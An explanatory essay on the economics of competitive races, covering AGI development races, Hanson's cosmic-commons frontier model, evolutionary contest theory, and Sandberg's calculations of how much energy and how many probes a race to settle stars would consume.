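Safety and speed do not always conflict. In the model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, more resources per firm always bring AGI sooner on average, and they also make it safer when there are few enough firms. Firms may also prefer to wait and learn from a rival's experiments, which is possible only if they survive them. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) shows that this chance to learn can cause too much delay, while a first-mover advantage can cause premature deployment.

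Progress in safety research reduces risk by less if labs respond by speeding up. In Gan's model, making safety research 25 per cent more productive would cut the risk from 75 to 63 per cent if the racing labs kept to the same speed. Because they go faster, the risk falls only to 66 per cent, which is still most of the reduction.

### What is second place worth?

The 50 per cent risk for two rivals assumes that losing is as bad as disaster. Suppose instead that a rival values the other side's victory at a share s of its own, with disaster at 0. When dangers add up and r is 1, the total risk for n equal rivals becomes

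(1 − s)(n − 1) / n

When rivals partly share values, their spending falls in proportion to the share s that they have in common. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, s equals 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. With two teams, capabilities between 0 and 1 (μ = 1) and no information about those capabilities, the risk of disaster falls from 50 per cent when s is 0 to zero once s reaches 0.5.

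The forum post *AI development incentive gradients are not uniformly terrible* makes the same point about a single decision. Suppose two equally safe teams compete and one considers moving money from safety to speed. The move is worthwhile only if the proportional fall in the team's chance of building a safe AI, divided by the proportional rise in its chance of winning, is less than 1 − s. For example, a shortcut might raise the chance of winning from 50 to 55 per cent, a proportional rise of 10 per cent, and reduce the chance that the AI is safe by 3 per cent of its former value. The ratio is 0.3, so the shortcut is worthwhile if s is 0, but not if s is 0.8.

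Tan assumes that second place is worth about nothing, because the winner would dominate the loser in every domain. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) lets the value of second place vary. Two states each choose whether to race towards superintelligence or to pause and make it safe. Racing carries a 15 per cent chance that the winner loses control of the superintelligence. If each state values catastrophe at 0 and its own victory at 1, the paper's formulas imply that two equally capable states can sustain a joint pause if each values the other's victory at 0.61 or more. A state would pause while its rival raced only if it valued the rival's victory at 0.90 or more. If capability predicts the winner half as reliably, these thresholds fall to 0.43 and 0.68.

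A government that fears foreign rule may still consider it far better than extinction, which would put s well above zero. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue in *Against racing to AGI* (2025) that states may also overestimate what they would gain by winning, and that racing makes their opponents more likely to race. Both points weaken the case for treating a loss as equal to disaster. But decision-makers act on their own beliefs, and some might consider a rival's victory worse than extinction.

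If only one rival sees value in the other's victory, that rival takes less risk and wins less often, just as the more tolerant rival wins less often when rivals bid resources. Wei Dai argues in *Trying to distill why strategy-stealing doesn’t work even for consequentialists* that a willingness to risk the world can be an advantage even in a negotiation that avoids the risk.

A disaster can destroy the whole prize only while it can reach every rival. Before anyone leaves the solar system, one failed AI project or one war could end every rival's chances. Once settlements are light-years apart, most accidents would destroy only the star system where they happened. An uncontrolled AI that spread between the stars would be an exception, though it might use other star systems for its own purposes instead of leaving them empty. The danger is therefore greatest during the contest to launch first,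 when rivals still have very few resources to spend.

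## Hanson's model of a settlement frontier

Rivals would waste most of a very large prize only if they kept spending what they captured and ignored what it could have earned them later. Robin Hanson expects settlers at a frontier to end up doing something like this. In *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (1998), he argues that settlers who hold resources back fall behind, so eventually only those who put everything into moving on remain at the frontier.

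Hanson was writing about the search for extraterrestrial life, where astronomers had mostly guessed at what an advanced civilisation would want. Some expected it to fill every available niche, while Carl Sagan and William Newman expected long-lived civilisations to be peaceful and to stop growing in number. Hanson wanted a prediction that would hold whatever most settlers wanted. He reasoned that if settlers differ, those whose choices make them fastest will be in front.

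### The premises

Hanson calls star systems "oases" and the probes that settle them "seeds". A seed lands in a system, builds industry from local material and launches more seeds. His prediction depends on five premises.

Unclaimed systems go to whoever arrives first. Hanson doubts that anyone could enforce an earlier claim against seeds that travel at a substantial fraction of the speed of light.

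Settlers also differ in their values, or their values change over time, and each colony can act independently. A stable government could keep expansion slow if it could control every settler, but in a 2008 chapter, *The Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier*, Hanson adds that this control would have to start early. While the economy near Earth is still growing fast, richer and more advanced ships sent from there can overrun settlers who break the rules, but once growth slows, those settlers are too far ahead to catch.

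Settlement proceeds in many hops, each short compared with the whole settled region. A seed may pass many stars before it lands, but it is more likely to fail the farther it flies. The fastest way to go a very long distance is therefore to stop often and build new seeds.

Hanson's model assumes that technology has stopped improving and that everyone has nearly the same technology. Hanson thinks this plausible once physics is well understood and engineers have explored most of the possible designs. Assadi explains in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* that this matters because when technology changes quickly, the practices that give an advantage change too, and selection has no time to spread any of them.

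Finally, the process has gone on long enough for selection to decide who is at the front.

Assadi gives the spread of farming as a historical example of this kind of selection. Early farmers were worse fed and had more disease than hunter-gatherers, but farming supported more people on the same land. Over thousands of years of fighting over territory, farmers displaced nearly everyone else, though few people would have chosen that outcome.

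### One survivor per system

The growth equation in Hanson's model is

G = N / A

N is the number of seeds a colony launches. A is the number that must set out, on average, for one to survive the journey. G is therefore the average number of a colony's seeds that arrive. At the very front, where nearly every system is still unclaimed, G is also the number of new colonies each colony founds.

The number of seeds depends on what the colony can afford:

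N = (R − F) / C

R stands for the resources the colony has gathered by launch, F for the fixed amount needed to build a launcher, and C for the amount needed for each seed. If a colony gathers 1,100 units and uses 100 on a launcher and 1 on each seed, it launches 1,000 seeds. If one in 500 survives, two seeds survive and G is 2.

A colony with a G of 2 can give up some of that growth for speed. Suppose each hop is 50 light-years and takes 100 years. A colony that also spends 100 years building its 1,000 seeds covers 50 light-years every 200 years, so its descendants advance at a quarter of the speed of light. If it could launch 500 seeds after only 50 years, G would fall to 1, but its descendants would advance at a third of the speed of light. After 12,000 years, the faster line would be 4,000 light-years out and the slower one 3,000. The slower settlers would have more descendants, but the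 faster ones would already have taken the best systems.

The hasty line can't cut its preparations much further. If each system launched only 400 seeds, fewer than one would survive on average, and the line would die out. The frontier therefore moves at the highest average speed that keeps G at 1 or above. Usually G is exactly 1, meaning that on average only one of the seeds launched from a system at the leading edge survives to settle another.

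This resembles the zero profit that Posner assumed under free entry. At Hanson's frontier, any colony that expects more than one surviving seed has spare resources, and some of its descendants will eventually use them to travel faster.

But while zero profit implies a D of 1, a G of 1 does not determine D. It means only that the number of colonies at the leading edge stays steady, whether each colony burns a whole star or a single asteroid to build its seeds.

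Much of the spending may go into better seeds. Suppose the risk of failure is the same for every light-year, and a trillion plain seeds must set out for one to arrive. If engineers halve that risk, the number needed falls to its square root, a million. A settler would then be willing to spend up to a million times as much on each better seed. Halving the risk again reduces the number to a thousand.

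In Hanson's model, when the risk per light-year is constant, settlers at the leading edge launch only after growth in their own system has begun to slow, because until then they gain more than they lose by waiting. If the first people to leave the solar system followed the same strategy, they would not set out in earnest until economic growth there slowed. In a steady wave of settlement, settlers are also willing to wait indefinitely for any investment whose returns keep up with the wave.

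### What the settlers leave behind

Hanson compares the frontier to a wildfire that burns the kindling and leaves slow-burning trunks mostly untouched. Settlers take whatever they can use quickly and move on. Collecting most of a star's light, or extracting much of its mass, might take too long to be worthwhile. Some systems stay empty because, in a crowded region, a seed is too likely to find its target already taken.

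The model therefore predicts vast unused resources behind the frontier, which was part of its appeal for Hanson. One survey of 230 nearby Sun-like stars had found that surrounding matter intercepted less than 1 per cent of each star's light. A wave of settlers could have passed through long ago and left the region looking much as it does now. Hanson also predicted signs that astronomers might look for, such as an active frontier at some distance and a shortage of the resources that support fast growth.

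Neither of Hanson's papers estimates how much of the total such settlers would waste, but some readers have taken the scenario as a case of extreme waste. *Against the Empire* (2008), for example, associates it with expansionist states whose military spending crowds out their real goals, although Hanson's 1998 model contains no wars.

In a 2026 forum comment, a writer who appears to be the philosopher Toby Ord (another participant calls him Toby) points out that the missing estimate is easy to overlook because the phrase "burning the cosmic commons" is so suggestive. Ord had thought that an uncoordinated rush would probably squander most of the galaxy's resources, but after looking into it he lowered his credence to about 30 per cent. He notes that Hanson's papers are compatible with a loss of less than a millionth, since settlers might use most of the starlight emitted during the race and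 still consume only a tiny fraction of all the light to come.

A rough calculation supports this. A star like the Sun shines for about 10 billion years. If settlers captured all its light for 100 years and used it all on seeds, they would use one part in 100 million of its lifetime output. Over 10,000 years, they would still use only one part in a million. The loss would be much larger if settlers could release a star's energy faster than the star radiates it. Hanson's equations don't specify how fast a colony can gather resources, so they allow either result.

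Hanson considers a possible later wave of more patient settlers, who move more slowly and use resources that grow too slowly to attract the first settlers. If this second wave travels at less than 79 per cent of the first wave's speed, it covers less than half the volume. He thinks the neglect of such waves is perhaps the most serious gap in his 1998 analysis.

### Those who stay

In the 2008 chapter, Hanson imagines life near the frontier in a million years. He gives at least a 5 per cent chance that his assumptions will apply well to at least 5 per cent of our descendants. He neither warns against this future nor recommends it, and he thinks its inhabitants could still find value and happiness in their lives. But they would have few luxuries, because anything spent on comfort could have gone into faster growth or travel.

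Ordinary contests take place mainly just behind the leading edge. The settlers in front have plenty of empty systems to choose from and rarely get in one another's way. Later arrivals find poorer systems and are more likely to meet a rival. They devote more resources to observing, fighting and defence, and they launch more but slower seeds. Since they have little chance of regaining the front by ordinary means, they also welcome gambles on speed.

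Some of this spending is avoidable even without a central government. Hanson suggests that competition might favour groups, which he calls "threads", whose members cooperate along a path behind the frontier. Members would keep outsiders away and avoid sending two seeds to the same system, so they would lose fewer resources to congestion than a group that didn't coordinate in this way.

The chapter also changes the forecast for the region far behind the frontier. That region would contain little except wreckage and abandoned colonies if every colony put all its resources into expanding, but a line can stay competitive for a long time while diverting a tiny fraction of its resources to other purposes. If a few settlers stayed at every occupied system, all the systems would soon be well developed. If settlers stayed at only a few systems, they could later send seeds to repopulate the rest.

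Selection works only weakly against staying behind, because staying puts settlers at so small a disadvantage. If the frontier settlers used up a tenth of each system and those who stayed made good use of the rest, D would be about 0.1.

This outcome depends on defenders having an advantage. Hanson assumes that conquering even a moderately developed system takes more resources than the system is worth, so the first settlers can keep it. The makeup of a region would then depend on which early arrivals chose to leave people behind.

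Assadi lists three conditions that could keep competition from deciding the future: world government, strong coordination between independent powers, and a strong defence advantage. At Hanson's frontier, a defence advantage would protect the systems that settlers already hold but would not stop the race for unclaimed ones. It could make that race more intense, because whoever arrives first would keep the system for good.

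### Selection in an ordinary contest

Hanson's settlers race over empty space, but selection can also change how much rivals spend competing for a single prize. In evolutionary game theory, a level of effort is evolutionarily stable if, once everyone has adopted it, a lone rival who tries a different level does worse than the others. Hehenkamp, Leininger and Possajennikov (2003), in *Evolutionary equilibrium in Tullock contests*, found that the stable level differs from the Nash equilibrium and can exceed the value of the prize.

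In the licence example, a firm that raised its spending from 25 to 35 would reduce its own profit from 25 to 23.3. But it would reduce the other firm's profit further, to 16.7, and so become more profitable than its rival. If the more profitable firm survives or attracts imitators, heavy spending spreads. Biologists call it spite when an animal accepts a loss to inflict a larger one on another.

To find where this stops, suppose one rival spends y while the other stays at x. The first rival's profit minus the second's is

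V · (yʳ − xʳ) / (yʳ + xʳ) − y + x

This difference is zero when y equals x. For x to be stable, every other choice of y must make it negative, so it must reach its highest point at y = x. One more unit of y raises the first term by

2rV · yʳ⁻¹ · xʳ / (yʳ + xʳ)²

When y equals x, this simplifies to rV / (2x). At the highest point it must equal the one unit of spending that it costs:

rV / (2x) = 1, so x = rV / 2

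The two rivals together spend rV, twice as much as in the Nash equilibrium. In the licence example r is 1, so each firm spends 50 and neither makes a profit. If one firm cut its spending to 40, its profit would rise from zero to 4.4, but its rival's would rise more, to 5.6.

With n rivals, each spends rV/n, so D equals r for any n. This formula, like the ordinary one, holds for r up to n/(n − 1). When r is 1, dissipation is full, as it is when rivals care only about beating the average. Leininger (2019), in *Is it really Overdissipation?*, shows that the two cases are equivalent more generally. In an all-pay auction between two rivals, selection doubles average spending from V to 2V.

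If r is above 1, the rivals together spend more than the prize is worth. With two rivals, r at 1.5 and a prize of 100, each spends 75 and loses 25 on average. In *Imitative Learning in Tullock Contests*, Sano (2009) finds the imitation behind this overspending implausible, because it can leave rivals worse off than if they had stayed out. Settlers who lost resources in every contest would also run out unless they could make up the loss elsewhere.

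*Evolutionary Equilibrium in Contests with Stochastic Participation* (Gu, Hehenkamp and Leininger, 2018) studies contests with an uncertain number of entrants. When rivals also choose how likely they are to enter, stable behaviour can lead to over-dissipation even if r is below 1.

Leininger objects to calling any of this over-dissipation. He argues that in nature, whatever the winner takes is no longer available to the losers. If each loser bears an equal share of that loss, the stake is nV/(n − 1), which for two rivals is twice the prize. Stable spending never exceeds this stake. His argument changes what the spending is compared with, but the rivals still use up the same amount. It also applies better to a fight over a system that someone already holds than to a race for an empty one, where the loser gives up nothing it had.

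Population size matters more in the contest for the stars. In the two-firm case, a firm that hurts its opponent hurts everyone else in the population. If settlers instead meet in random pairs, and selection depends on how each does relative to the average of all the others, harming one opponent lowers that average only slightly. With M settlers in total and r = 1, the same reasoning gives D = M / (2(M − 1)).

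| Settlers in the population (M) | D in each two-sided contest |
|---|---|
| 2 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 0.67 |
| 10 | 0.56 |
| 100 | 0.51 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.50 |

With a million settlers, selection leads to almost exactly the same spending as self-interest. Spite could raise spending a great deal between two rival powers, but two powers may not last through enough contests for selection to shape them. A frontier with many settlers has more variation for selection to act on, but spite no longer gives settlers an advantage there. If selection makes them more wasteful, it is more likely to do so by changing what they value, as Hanson supposes.

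### How many hops?

Changing what settlers value takes many generations. Ord doubts that settling a galaxy would involve enough of them, because ships could probably reach every star in one or two hops, which would be more efficient.

The number of hops matters a great deal because small advantages compound. Suppose one line of settlers cares only about expansion and gains 1 per cent on everyone else with each hop. After two hops, it has gained about 2 per cent. But the galaxy is about 100,000 light-years across, so settlers who move 50 light-years at a time need 2,000 hops to cross it. Over that many hops, the line's numbers grow by a factor of about 400 million relative to the others. If it started as one settler in a million, it would end up outnumbering the rest by about 400 to one.

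Ord thinks selection is more of a problem between galaxies. Another participant in the discussion suggested that direct journeys might become uncompetitive beyond about ten times the distance between neighbouring galaxies. If that limit is 30 million light-years, settlers would need about 500 hops to reach the edge of the accessible universe. A line that began as one in a million and gained 1 per cent per hop would multiply its relative numbers by about 145 and still be very rare, but with a gain of 5 per cent per hop it would take over.

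Settlers may also prefer fewer stops. Sandberg finds that it is effective to expand slowly nearby and then use the resources gained there for fast journeys far away. In that case, most settlers would descend from a few generations of ships, so selection would have little time to affect them.

Selection also requires variation. Carl Shulman, who co-wrote *Racing to the Precipice*, argued in 2012 that digital systems can compare copies of their instructions and correct errors, which makes mutation far rarer than in living things. Assadi adds that AI systems need not age or die, and that their owners might be able to reset any whose goals had drifted. If so, the values of settlers at a distant frontier would depend mostly on who launched the first ships. Hanson's 2008 chapter allows for this, because even one or two early groups determined to win at any cost could come to dominate after enough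 generations of competition.

### Can settlers with other aims keep up?

Shulman mainly argued that settlers who want more than expansion need not fall behind. He imagined two neighbouring civilisations that set out at about the same time. The Eudaimonians want to fill star systems with people who lead happy and interesting lives, while the Locusts want only to expand as fast as possible. The Eudaimonians can also expand at nearly full speed, then turn to their other aims once they have reached the most distant galaxies available.

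To do this, their probes need only a few extra instructions, which add very little to the AI system, maps and huge store of technical knowledge that a probe already needs. Shulman suggested that the extra instructions might slow a probe by one part in a trillion. By the time the Locusts had travelled 10 billion light-years, the Eudaimonians would be a hundredth of a light-year behind, or less than four days at close to the speed of light. Variations in the distance between stars would affect their progress more.

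Cosmic expansion limits how far anyone can travel, so the race ends before this small handicap can add up. In an endless universe full of unclaimed matter, the handicap would eventually decide the outcome.

One commenter agreed that patient settlers could keep a large share, but thought this would take a lot of foresight and self-control. Another replied that programming self-control into a probe is easier than finding a human with that much patience. Hanson pointed Shulman to his own discussion of settlers who fall behind and decide to stay.

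Shulman's argument is mainly about who gets the stars. The Eudaimonians would also take star systems apart for fuel, but only as long as the extra speed let them save more than they burnt. As the reachable universe fills up, extra speed gains them less, and they have no reason to burn the last systems they settle.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith is less confident. In a July 2025 talk, he separated two problems that people often confuse. In the first, every rival wastes resources although all of them would prefer a slower race. He is fairly optimistic that better technology for making agreements could prevent much of this waste. In the second problem, some rivals want to expand and consume for its own sake, so they have no reason to accept a truce.

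Shulman's case relies on what the AI researcher Paul Christiano calls the strategy-stealing assumption, that those with good values can copy any strategy their competitors use and differ only in what they do with the resources they win. Carlsmith thinks the assumption could fail. A Locust might burn a galaxy to travel 1 per cent faster, while anyone with a use for the galaxy would hesitate. Those with good values might also refuse to lie or steal, or might have vulnerable people to protect. And competitors who don't care whether their values change don't need to use resources to keep them fixed.

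A Tullock contest shows when the willingness to burn resources is an advantage. Suppose the prize is worth 100, r is 1 and a Locust burns 50. An ordinary rival does best to spend about 21 and wins 29 per cent of the time. If the Locust burns 100, the rival does best to stay out. But if each side has only 1 to spend, both spend it all and their chances are equal. The Locust gains an edge only when its rival has enough resources that holding some back is worthwhile. Neither side would have that much early in a race for a galaxy, so the difference in values should matter more once both hold a substantial part of what they can reach.

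Carlsmith's remedy is to stop such rivals from arising or growing strong, which might mean limiting settlement, reproduction or the kinds of AI system that anyone may create. He finds this frightening too, since the power to enforce such limits could lead to tyranny or stagnation. He is also unsure how bad a future of Locusts would be. They would have to build spaceships and solve new problems, so they would probably be highly intelligent, and they might be conscious. But he thinks the best outcomes probably require some limits on competition, because a future of Locusts could plausibly be very bad.

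Another participant in the 2026 discussion thinks few actors are likely to hold strongly Locust-like values. If ships can cross the galaxy in a couple of hops, selection will have little chance to produce such settlers there, but somebody could still build them on purpose.

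## How much speed and how many probes a race would consume

Crossing the galaxy in one or two hops would leave selection little time to change what settlers want, but the crossing would still take a lot of energy. Two rivals aiming for the same distant star each want to arrive first, and the energy a ship needs rises steeply near the speed of light. In *Space races*, Sandberg calculates how much such a race could consume, assuming that both sides can turn matter into energy without loss.

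### The price of speed

A probe of mass M that moves at speed v carries kinetic energy

E = (γ − 1)Mc²

where c is the speed of light and γ is 1/√(1 − v²/c²). At rest γ is 1, and it grows without limit as the speed approaches c. The table covers a journey of 100,000 light-years, roughly the width of the galaxy. It gives energy in multiples of Mc², the energy that the payload would release if all its mass turned into energy.

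| Speed | Journey time (years) | Energy to launch the payload | Energy to launch the payload and the fuel to stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9c | 111,111 | 1.3 | 5.6 |
| 0.99c | 101,010 | 6.1 | 86 |
| 0.999c | 100,100 | 21 | 955 |
| 0.9999c | 100,010 | 70 | 9,860 |

On a trip of 100,000 light-years, raising a probe's speed from 0.99c to 0.999c takes about 3.5 times the energy and saves about 910 years. Raising it again to 0.9999c takes about 3.3 times the energy needed for 0.999c and saves about 90 more years. Any further increase can save at most about 10 years, because light itself takes 100,000 years to make the trip.

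The last column assumes a perfect rocket, which turns all its fuel into light and shines it forwards to slow down. Even then, stopping one kilogram from 0.99c takes a launch mass of 14 kilograms, and stopping it from 0.999c takes 45. The launcher has to accelerate all of that mass, so each extra nine in the speed takes about ten times as much energy, instead of three times as much.

The faster a group with a fixed stock of matter launches its probes, the fewer it can build. If it builds probes from a fraction f of the stock and burns the rest to launch them, their Lorentz factor γ equals 1/f. Using half the stock for probes gives a speed of 0.87c, a tenth gives 0.995c, and a hundredth gives 0.99995c.

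### Stopping, dust and heat

Real engines fall well short of the perfect rocket. Armstrong and Sandberg (2013), in *Eternity in six hours*, consider a 30-gram payload that can copy itself from local material. An antimatter rocket needs an initial mass of 3.2 kilograms to stop this payload from 0.99c. A fusion rocket needs about 14 tonnes to stop it from 0.8c, and a fission rocket needs 31 tonnes to stop it from only 0.5c. To stop it from 0.99c, a fission rocket would have to outweigh Jupiter. The available engine therefore limits speed unless the probe has another brake, such as a magnetic sail that drags against the target galaxy's magnetic field.

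Dust also limits a probe's speed. At 0.99c, a grain weighing about a billionth of a gram hits with the energy of a grenade. Sandberg's rough rule is that a probe breaks up if a grain hits with more energy than it takes to break the bonds holding the probe together, which is about 66 megajoules per kilogram for diamond. A heavier probe can therefore survive higher speeds, though it takes more energy to accelerate. If the largest grain on the route weighs 2.5 micrograms, the limit is 0.63c for a 1-kilogram probe, 0.97c for 10 kilograms and 0.9995c for 100 kilograms.

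Finer dust wears the surface away. Hoang and colleagues (2016), in *The interaction of relativistic spacecrafts with the interstellar medium*, calculate that a probe at 0.2c loses about half a millimetre of its surface after sweeping through 3 × 10¹⁷ hydrogen atoms per square centimetre and the accompanying dust. A probe meets that much gas in about half a light-year at the density Sandberg assumes. At that rate, a probe crossing the whole galaxy would lose more than 90 metres. Faster probes hit the dust harder, and *Radiation conditions in relativistic interstellar flight* (2020) points out that no theory yet describes how solid grains behave in such collisions. Space between galaxies is far emptier, so Armstrong and Sandberg suggest launching long-range probes from staging points outside the Milky Way.

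Gas heats the probe as well. At 0.94c, hydrogen in its path delivers 150 kilowatts per square metre, about 110 times the intensity of sunlight at Earth. A cube one metre across would reach the melting point of iron at about 0.997c. A rod of the same length with a front of one square centimetre could reach 0.99995c before getting that hot.

Energy is a weaker constraint than any of these. *Redshifted civilizations, galactic empires, and the Fermi paradox* (2025) estimates that one Sun-like star could power tens of thousands of ships, each 100 metres wide, at a Lorentz factor (γ) of around 10,000. Such a ship would take about four hours longer than light to cross the galaxy.

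### How far one solar system can reach

Armstrong and Sandberg ask what it would take to send probes from the solar system to every reachable galaxy. Their plan starts with a square kilometre of solar panels on Mercury. The panels power mines and launchers that put more collectors into orbit around the Sun, and those collectors power more mining. On their assumptions, the mining uses up the whole planet in 31 years, and the launch that follows is brief.

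| Engine for stopping | Speed | Launch mass | Galaxies in reach | Sun's output needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission | 0.5c | 35 tonnes | 116 million | 30 minutes |
| Fusion | 0.8c | 15 tonnes | 762 million | 6 hours |
| Antimatter | 0.99c | 5 kg | 4.13 billion | 2.3 hours |

If the payload weighed 500 tonnes instead of 30 grams, the launches would take between about 900 and 11,400 years.

The antimatter plan sends 40 probes to each galaxy, because only about one in 31 would survive the dust on the longest journeys. Armstrong and Sandberg say this guarantees an arrival, but on those journeys dust would destroy all 40 about 27 per cent of the time. A 99 per cent chance that at least one arrives would take about 140 probes per galaxy, which would raise the launch time to roughly eight hours. The amount of dust matters much more. If there were ten times as many dangerous grains, each of the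 most distant galaxies would need about 7 × 10¹⁴ probes. Sending that many to every galaxy would take the Sun's full output for about five billion years.

Some of this spending would make sense even without a rival. The expansion of the universe carries galaxies away, so a probe at 0.99c has 36 times as many within reach as one at 0.5c. Stopping to refuel can partly make up for a lower speed. Sandberg reports that a probe at 0.5c gets 86 per cent farther if it stops and accelerates again every billion years. Within a single galaxy, a lone settler could use slow probes. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) estimates that a probe at 0.01c needs only a few hours of power from a square kilometre of solar collectors.

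A race therefore increases the amount of matter a group needs for its probes, but the total is still small. A lone group that wanted to reach everything as early as possible would send fast probes to distant targets and slower ones to nearby targets, so that all arrived together. Sandberg calculates that this takes about 3.7 kilograms of matter per kilogram of probe. In a race, a group that did this would lose the nearby targets. If it instead sent every probe at 0.999c, it would need about 22 kilograms of matter per kilogram of probe. Sending a tonne of probes to each of 10¹⁰ stars at that speed would use as much matter as an asteroid about 6 kilometres across.

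### Why a small lead can decide everything

Sandberg assumes that nobody can profitably take a system once someone else has settled it. Whoever arrives first then keeps it for as long as its star lasts, whether the lead was 900 years or a few hours. A lead is valuable because it shuts the other side out. The extra time itself is worth very little, since 90 years adds less than one part in 100 million to the light the owner can use over the lifetime of a star like the Sun.

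The race is therefore an all-pay auction in which the bids are speeds, and two equal rivals in such an auction spend, between them, the whole value of the prize on average. Bids on that scale would be enormous. The Sun will emit about 1.2 × 10⁴⁴ joules of light over its lifetime, while a 5-kilogram probe at 0.99c carries 2.7 × 10¹⁸ joules of kinetic energy. Each further nine in the speed multiplies the probe's energy by a little over three, so it would take about 50 more nines for one probe to carry as much energy as the Sun's lifetime output.

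Even if engineers solved the problems of dust and heat, drag would end the bidding for higher speeds long before that. Once a probe's Lorentz factor γ passes 10⁸, its collisions with the faint radiation left over from the Big Bang are energetic enough to create new particles and cause significant drag.

### A speed limit as a cap on bids

*Caps on Political Lobbying* (Che and Gale, 1998) analyzes an all-pay auction in which two lobbyists face a legal limit, m, on what each can spend. Suppose the prize is worth 100 to both and m is 10. If both spend 10, each wins half the time and expects a profit of 40. A lower bid would certainly lose, and the law forbids a higher one. Both therefore bid m, and the total waste is 2m, or 20.

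This holds whenever m is below V/2. A cap between V/2 and V does not change average spending. If m is 70, for example, each rival bids 70 about 60 per cent of the time and otherwise picks an amount between 0 and 40. The average bid is still 50, so D is still 1.

If nobody can send a 5-kilogram probe faster than 0.99c, m is about 2 × 10⁻²⁶ of a star's lifetime light. Both rivals then go as fast as they can, so D is about 5 × 10⁻²⁶.

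A cap can also increase waste when the rivals are unequal. Without a cap, two rivals that value a prize at 1 and 0.5 spend a total of 0.375 on average, and the stronger rival wins three-quarters of the time. With a cap of 0.24, both bid the maximum, so total spending rises to 0.48 and each wins half the time. The cap prevents the stronger rival from bidding high enough to discourage the weaker one. This can happen only if the cap is a large fraction of the prize's value, which a speed limit is not.

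Szech (2015), in *Tie-breaks and bid-caps in all-pay auctions*, shows that the choice of rule for breaking ties between equal bids changes the equilibrium. In space, one rival might win most ties because it starts slightly closer to the target. But with launch costs this low, the other would still find it worthwhile to compete for a one-in-a-million chance of winning.

A speed limit may be less rigid than a law, because a group that adds shielding can go a little faster. The limit then only means that extra speed takes more resources. Kaplan and Wettstein, in *Caps on Political Lobbying: Comment*, show that such a soft cap does not reduce total spending. Whoever spends more still makes the higher bid, so rivals spend as much as before and get less for it. Che and Gale (2006), in *Caps on Political Lobbying: Reply*, add that a soft cap can even raise spending if it hampers the stronger rival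 more and so narrows the gap. By this reasoning, a speed limit that shielding can raise would return D to 1.

But Kaplan and Wettstein's result requires that the higher bid always wins. In practice, luck could also affect the outcome, since one probe might brake more slowly than another or take longer to find a landing site. Jia, Skaperdas and Vaidya's *Contest Functions* describes how the odds of winning depend on effort when luck plays a part. If luck shifts each side's result by a random amount, the odds depend on the gap between their efforts.

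Suppose luck gives each arrival a standard deviation of 5 years. Between equal rivals, planning to arrive one year sooner then raises the chance of winning by about 5.6 percentage points. Let T be the number of years by which a probe trails a beam of light, and C the cost of launching it. Close to the speed of light, C is proportional to 1/√T, so saving one more year costs C/(2T). Rivals stop when that cost equals the gain:

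C / (2T) = 0.056V, so C = 0.11 · T · V

For a 5-kilogram probe and a prize equal to the light one star emits over its lifetime, T is about a hundred-millionth of a second and D is about 10⁻¹⁶. Making the probe a trillion times heavier, with nearly all the extra mass in its shield, would raise D only to about 10⁻⁸. Probes can't travel faster than light, so rivals would have almost no travel time left to save long before they had used much of the prize.

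### Probes as lottery tickets

Once both sides travel as fast as they can, they can still compete by sending more probes. Sandberg compares the extra probes to lottery tickets. If all the probes have the same design and independent luck decides which arrives first, each is equally likely to win, so a rival that launches 60 out of 100 wins 60 per cent of the time. This is a Tullock contest with r = 1. Two equal rivals would each spend a quarter of V on probes, and D would rise to 0.5. They might also launch probes that will probably fail, since even an unreliable probe has some chance of winning.

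For one star, a quarter of V would be enough for each side to send about 10²⁵ antimatter probes. If they arrived over ten years, the average gap between arrivals would be about 10⁻¹⁷ seconds, in which light travels a few billionths of a metre. A lead that short seems unlikely to give either side possession of the star system.

Suppose instead that a lead counts only if it lasts at least a day. Ten years contain about 3,650 days, so once each side has sent several thousand probes, both will probably land some within the first day or so. Further probes would mainly make a tie more certain. Sending 4,000 antimatter probes to each of 10¹⁰ stars would take about as much energy as the Sun emits in 23 days, or in a million years if each payload weighed 500 tonnes. Even the larger amount is only about one part in 10,000 of the Sun's lifetime output.

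The comparison to a lottery would be weaker still if one side's probes tended to succeed or fail together. For example, if they all had the same design flaw, sending a thousand would give no better chance of success than sending one.

So the lottery restores a Tullock contest, but only until extra probes stop improving anyone's chances. For waste to reach the scale of D = 0.5, extra probes would have to keep improving a side's chances after both sides had landed, as they would if the sides fought over the system and used the extra ships as escorts. The rivals would also need enough resources to waste that much, and in a first race out of the solar system they would not have them.

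### When one side is richer

Sandberg finds that the richer group wins everything if both sides can see each other's plans. Suppose one group has 1,000 tonnes of matter and the other has 500, and both send a one-tonne probe to each of the same 100 stars, 100,000 light-years away. The richer group's probes reach a γ of 10 and the poorer group's reach a γ of 5, so the richer group's probes arrive about 1,560 years earlier.

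The poorer group could instead aim at only 25 stars. Its γ would then be 20, and it would reach them about 380 years ahead of the richer group. But if the richer group anticipates this, it can send slightly more than 500 tonnes to those 25 stars and use the rest to reach the other 75 unopposed. Knowing this, the poorer group has little reason to launch. It does better if it can hide its choice of targets, or if a speed limit stops the richer group from using its advantage.

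Waiting can also help, because over a billion light-years, a speed gain of one part in a billion makes up for a year's delay. Rivals that expect better engines should therefore wait until their technology stops improving, when the richer group wins. This gives the poorer group a reason to launch early and in secret.

A group can also overcome a disadvantage by collecting resources nearby first. In Sandberg's example, one group spends 80 per cent of a solar system's resources to reach a target 200 light-years away at 0.83c, which takes 240 years. The other group can reach only 0.55c, so the journey would take it 361 years. If it first takes over neighbouring systems and then uses everything it has gained for one fast journey, it arrives after 214 years. To win this way, it has to spend between 7 and 40 years gathering resources.

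The example leaves out the time needed to build industry in the captured systems, which Sandberg elsewhere puts at about 40 years. Adding those years would delay the second group to 254 years, and it would lose. But over millions of light-years, a 40-year delay hardly matters, and the strategy works easily. The first group could also have claimed the nearby systems itself, and Sandberg regards its failure to do so as a major mistake.

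When a journey involves many stops, the time spent at each can matter more than ship speed. *The Search for Technosignatures* (2026) notes that the speed of a settlement front depends on both. With hops of 50 light-years and 40 years of building at each stop, raising ship speed from 0.99c to 0.999c shortens each cycle of travel and building by less than half a year. Finishing the building one year sooner would save more than twice as much time.

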